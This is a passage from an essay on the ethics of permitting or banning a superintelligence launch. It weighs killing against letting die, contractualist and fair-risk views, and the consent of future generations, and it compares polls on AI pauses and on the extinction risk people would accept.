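A government that bans superintelligence stops others from building it. A lifeguard who stays in his chair lets a swimmer drown, but someone who ties him to the chair does something much closer to killing her. Deaths during a pause can therefore be closer to killing or to letting die, depending on whether the government stopped others from building superintelligence or only declined to build it itself.

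| Decision | What the decision-maker does to those who die |
|---|---|
| A company launches, and its AI kills people | Kills them |
| A company declines to build, and people die of disease | Fails to save them |
| A government allows a launch, and the AI kills people | Fails to protect them |
| A government bans a launch, and people die of disease | Stops someone from saving them |

Bostrom distinguishes between killing people at random and letting technology advance. This distinction is a better defence for a government that stands aside than for the company that launches the AI. It is a weak defence even for the government, because protecting people from being killed is a large part of a government's job.

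Stopping a rescue can still be right. If the lifeguard could reach the swimmer only by driving a speedboat through a crowd of bathers, a bystander should hold him back. The swimmer has a claim to help, but not to help that puts other people in grave danger without their agreement. The more dangerous it would be to launch advanced AI, the easier it is to justify a ban on these grounds. A ban is harder to justify if it also stops people from building narrow medical AI, since that would be like holding back a second lifeguard who has only a rope and endangers no one else.

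### Whether complaints add up

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones, a worker at a television station, is trapped under equipment that gives him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him immediately would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him immediately however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as Jones's. On this view, we should compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them together.

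Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He hesitates to rely on that figure, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to strange conclusions. Each person faces about the same risk as on a 250-mile car journey, which most of us would accept for a modest benefit. But this comparison leaves out that everyone would die together, which many people will think is what matters.

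At higher risks, comparing complaints one person at a time may not protect people who don't want to take them. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Ali has 50 good years ahead and wants no more, so he would lose five years on average. Beth has two years left, and a successful launch would give her 22. Launching would raise her average from 2 years to 19.8, so she would lose almost 18 years by waiting. Her complaint against waiting is stronger than Ali's against launching, even if billions of people are like Ali and only a thousand are like Beth. Ali's complaint is stronger only if a year lost by being killed counts at least 3.6 times as much as a year lost by not being saved.

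One could instead judge the complaints people would have once the outcome is known. If the launch failed, Ali would have lost 50 years, not five, while Beth would lose only 20 by waiting. But this method leaves out how unlikely a harm is. Sooner or later an aircraft will crash on somebody's house, and no passenger's convenience could outweigh that person's complaint, so the method would make air travel wrong. Philosophers who compare complaints one at a time disagree about which of these consequences is easier to accept.

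Hansson suggested in 2003 that people may expose someone to a risk if doing so is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. You may endanger me by driving because I may endanger you in the same way, and we both benefit from being able to drive. This seems a promising but demanding test for superintelligence. A farmer in Chad would face the same chance of extinction as the shareholders of an AI company, so she would need a firm assurance of getting the same medicines. Insurance, the usual remedy when a fair system harms someone, could not compensate anyone if a launch caused extinction.

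### People who cannot answer

Parents may consent to a dangerous operation for a dying child, but no hospital would let them consent to the same operation for a healthy child in the hope that she might live to 1,000. Future people do not yet have parents who could consent for them. If a launch succeeded and pollsters in 2200 asked whether it had been right to take the risk, most people would presumably say yes, since they would never have been born without it. If the launch failed, nobody would be left to ask. The poll would therefore find as much support for a launch with a 99% risk as for one with a 1% risk. People born after a long pause might be equally grateful for the pause.

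If people who never exist lose nothing, an AI launch that kills everyone wrongs no future person, and only the living need to consent to the risk. If future people do count, someone has to represent them because they cannot vote. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. A commissioner can argue for clean air in 2100 because people will be alive then to breathe it. To argue against extinction on behalf of future people, the commissioner would first have to decide whether they have an interest in being born.

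Häggström has some sympathy with giving weight to future generations but now considers it "an impractical detour". In his view, if AI might kill the people now reading about it, the fact that they have not consented is enough reason to object.

### What people say they want

Pollsters have mostly asked Americans whether to slow, regulate or ban advanced AI. The table compares Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its results deserve some extra caution.

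| Pollster and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight: 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% in favour, 16% opposed, 17% not sure |
| Future of Life Institute: US adults, 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
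| The same | Slow, heavily regulated development | Nearly three-quarters in favour |
| AI Policy Institute: 1,007 likely US voters, 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| The same | Safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
| The same | A temporary ban or no rules | 63% to 17% |

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's results, 63% of voters prefer a ban to one alternative but only 21% prefer it to another, so campaigners could accurately cite either figure if they named the alternative. The two results from the Future of Life Institute overlap, so at least a third of its respondents must have supported both a pause and slow development. Many people seem to want more careful development without being committed to one way of achieving it. This fits Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds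 of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), in which 63% of adults chose "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly".

Americans are more hostile when asked more bluntly. In an informal online poll of a few hundred people, 75% thought building superintelligent AI was a bad idea and only 6% thought it a good one. But people who oppose AI don't always make it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. "Don't care" is unfair to people who may think that rent is more urgent, or that their vote won't affect AI. It would certainly be wrong to treat the low priority they give AI as consent to the risk.

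The closest thing to a survey of acceptable risk comes from Australia. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. Noetel (2026), one of the researchers, adds that nine in ten said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust. A launch with a one-in-30-million chance of killing everyone would mean about 270 expected deaths. In Bostrom's basic worked case, people now alive should launch at a 19% risk, which is nearly six million times higher. However, the respondents were setting a general standard for AI, not deciding what risk of extinction to accept in exchange for centuries of life.

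A few people have said how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in 2023 that he would not halt AI development if its risk of extinction were below 2%, a limit he called his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be slightly less than half.

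There is little evidence, most of it old, about whether people want the much longer life they might gain in return for the risk. In a 2013 Pew survey, 38% of American adults said they would want medical treatments that let them live to 120 or more, and 56% said they would not. The informal online polls also included the idea of living forever in perfect health and youth, which was more popular than most of the other futuristic ideas in them. The results may differ mostly because of the wording, since only the online question specified perfect health.

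There seems to be no representative survey on whether people would accept a risk of extinction in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI. Häggström is confident that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000, but he is guessing. On one website, visitors can vote on whether to build superintelligence with a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of extinction. However, these voters are self-selected and cannot choose to wait until the odds improve.

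A proper survey would have to include that option and specify how long people would live and who would get the treatment. It should also ask respondents separately whether they would take the risk for themselves and whether a company or government may take it for everyone, because many people accept risks, such as riding a motorcycle, that they would never force on a neighbour.
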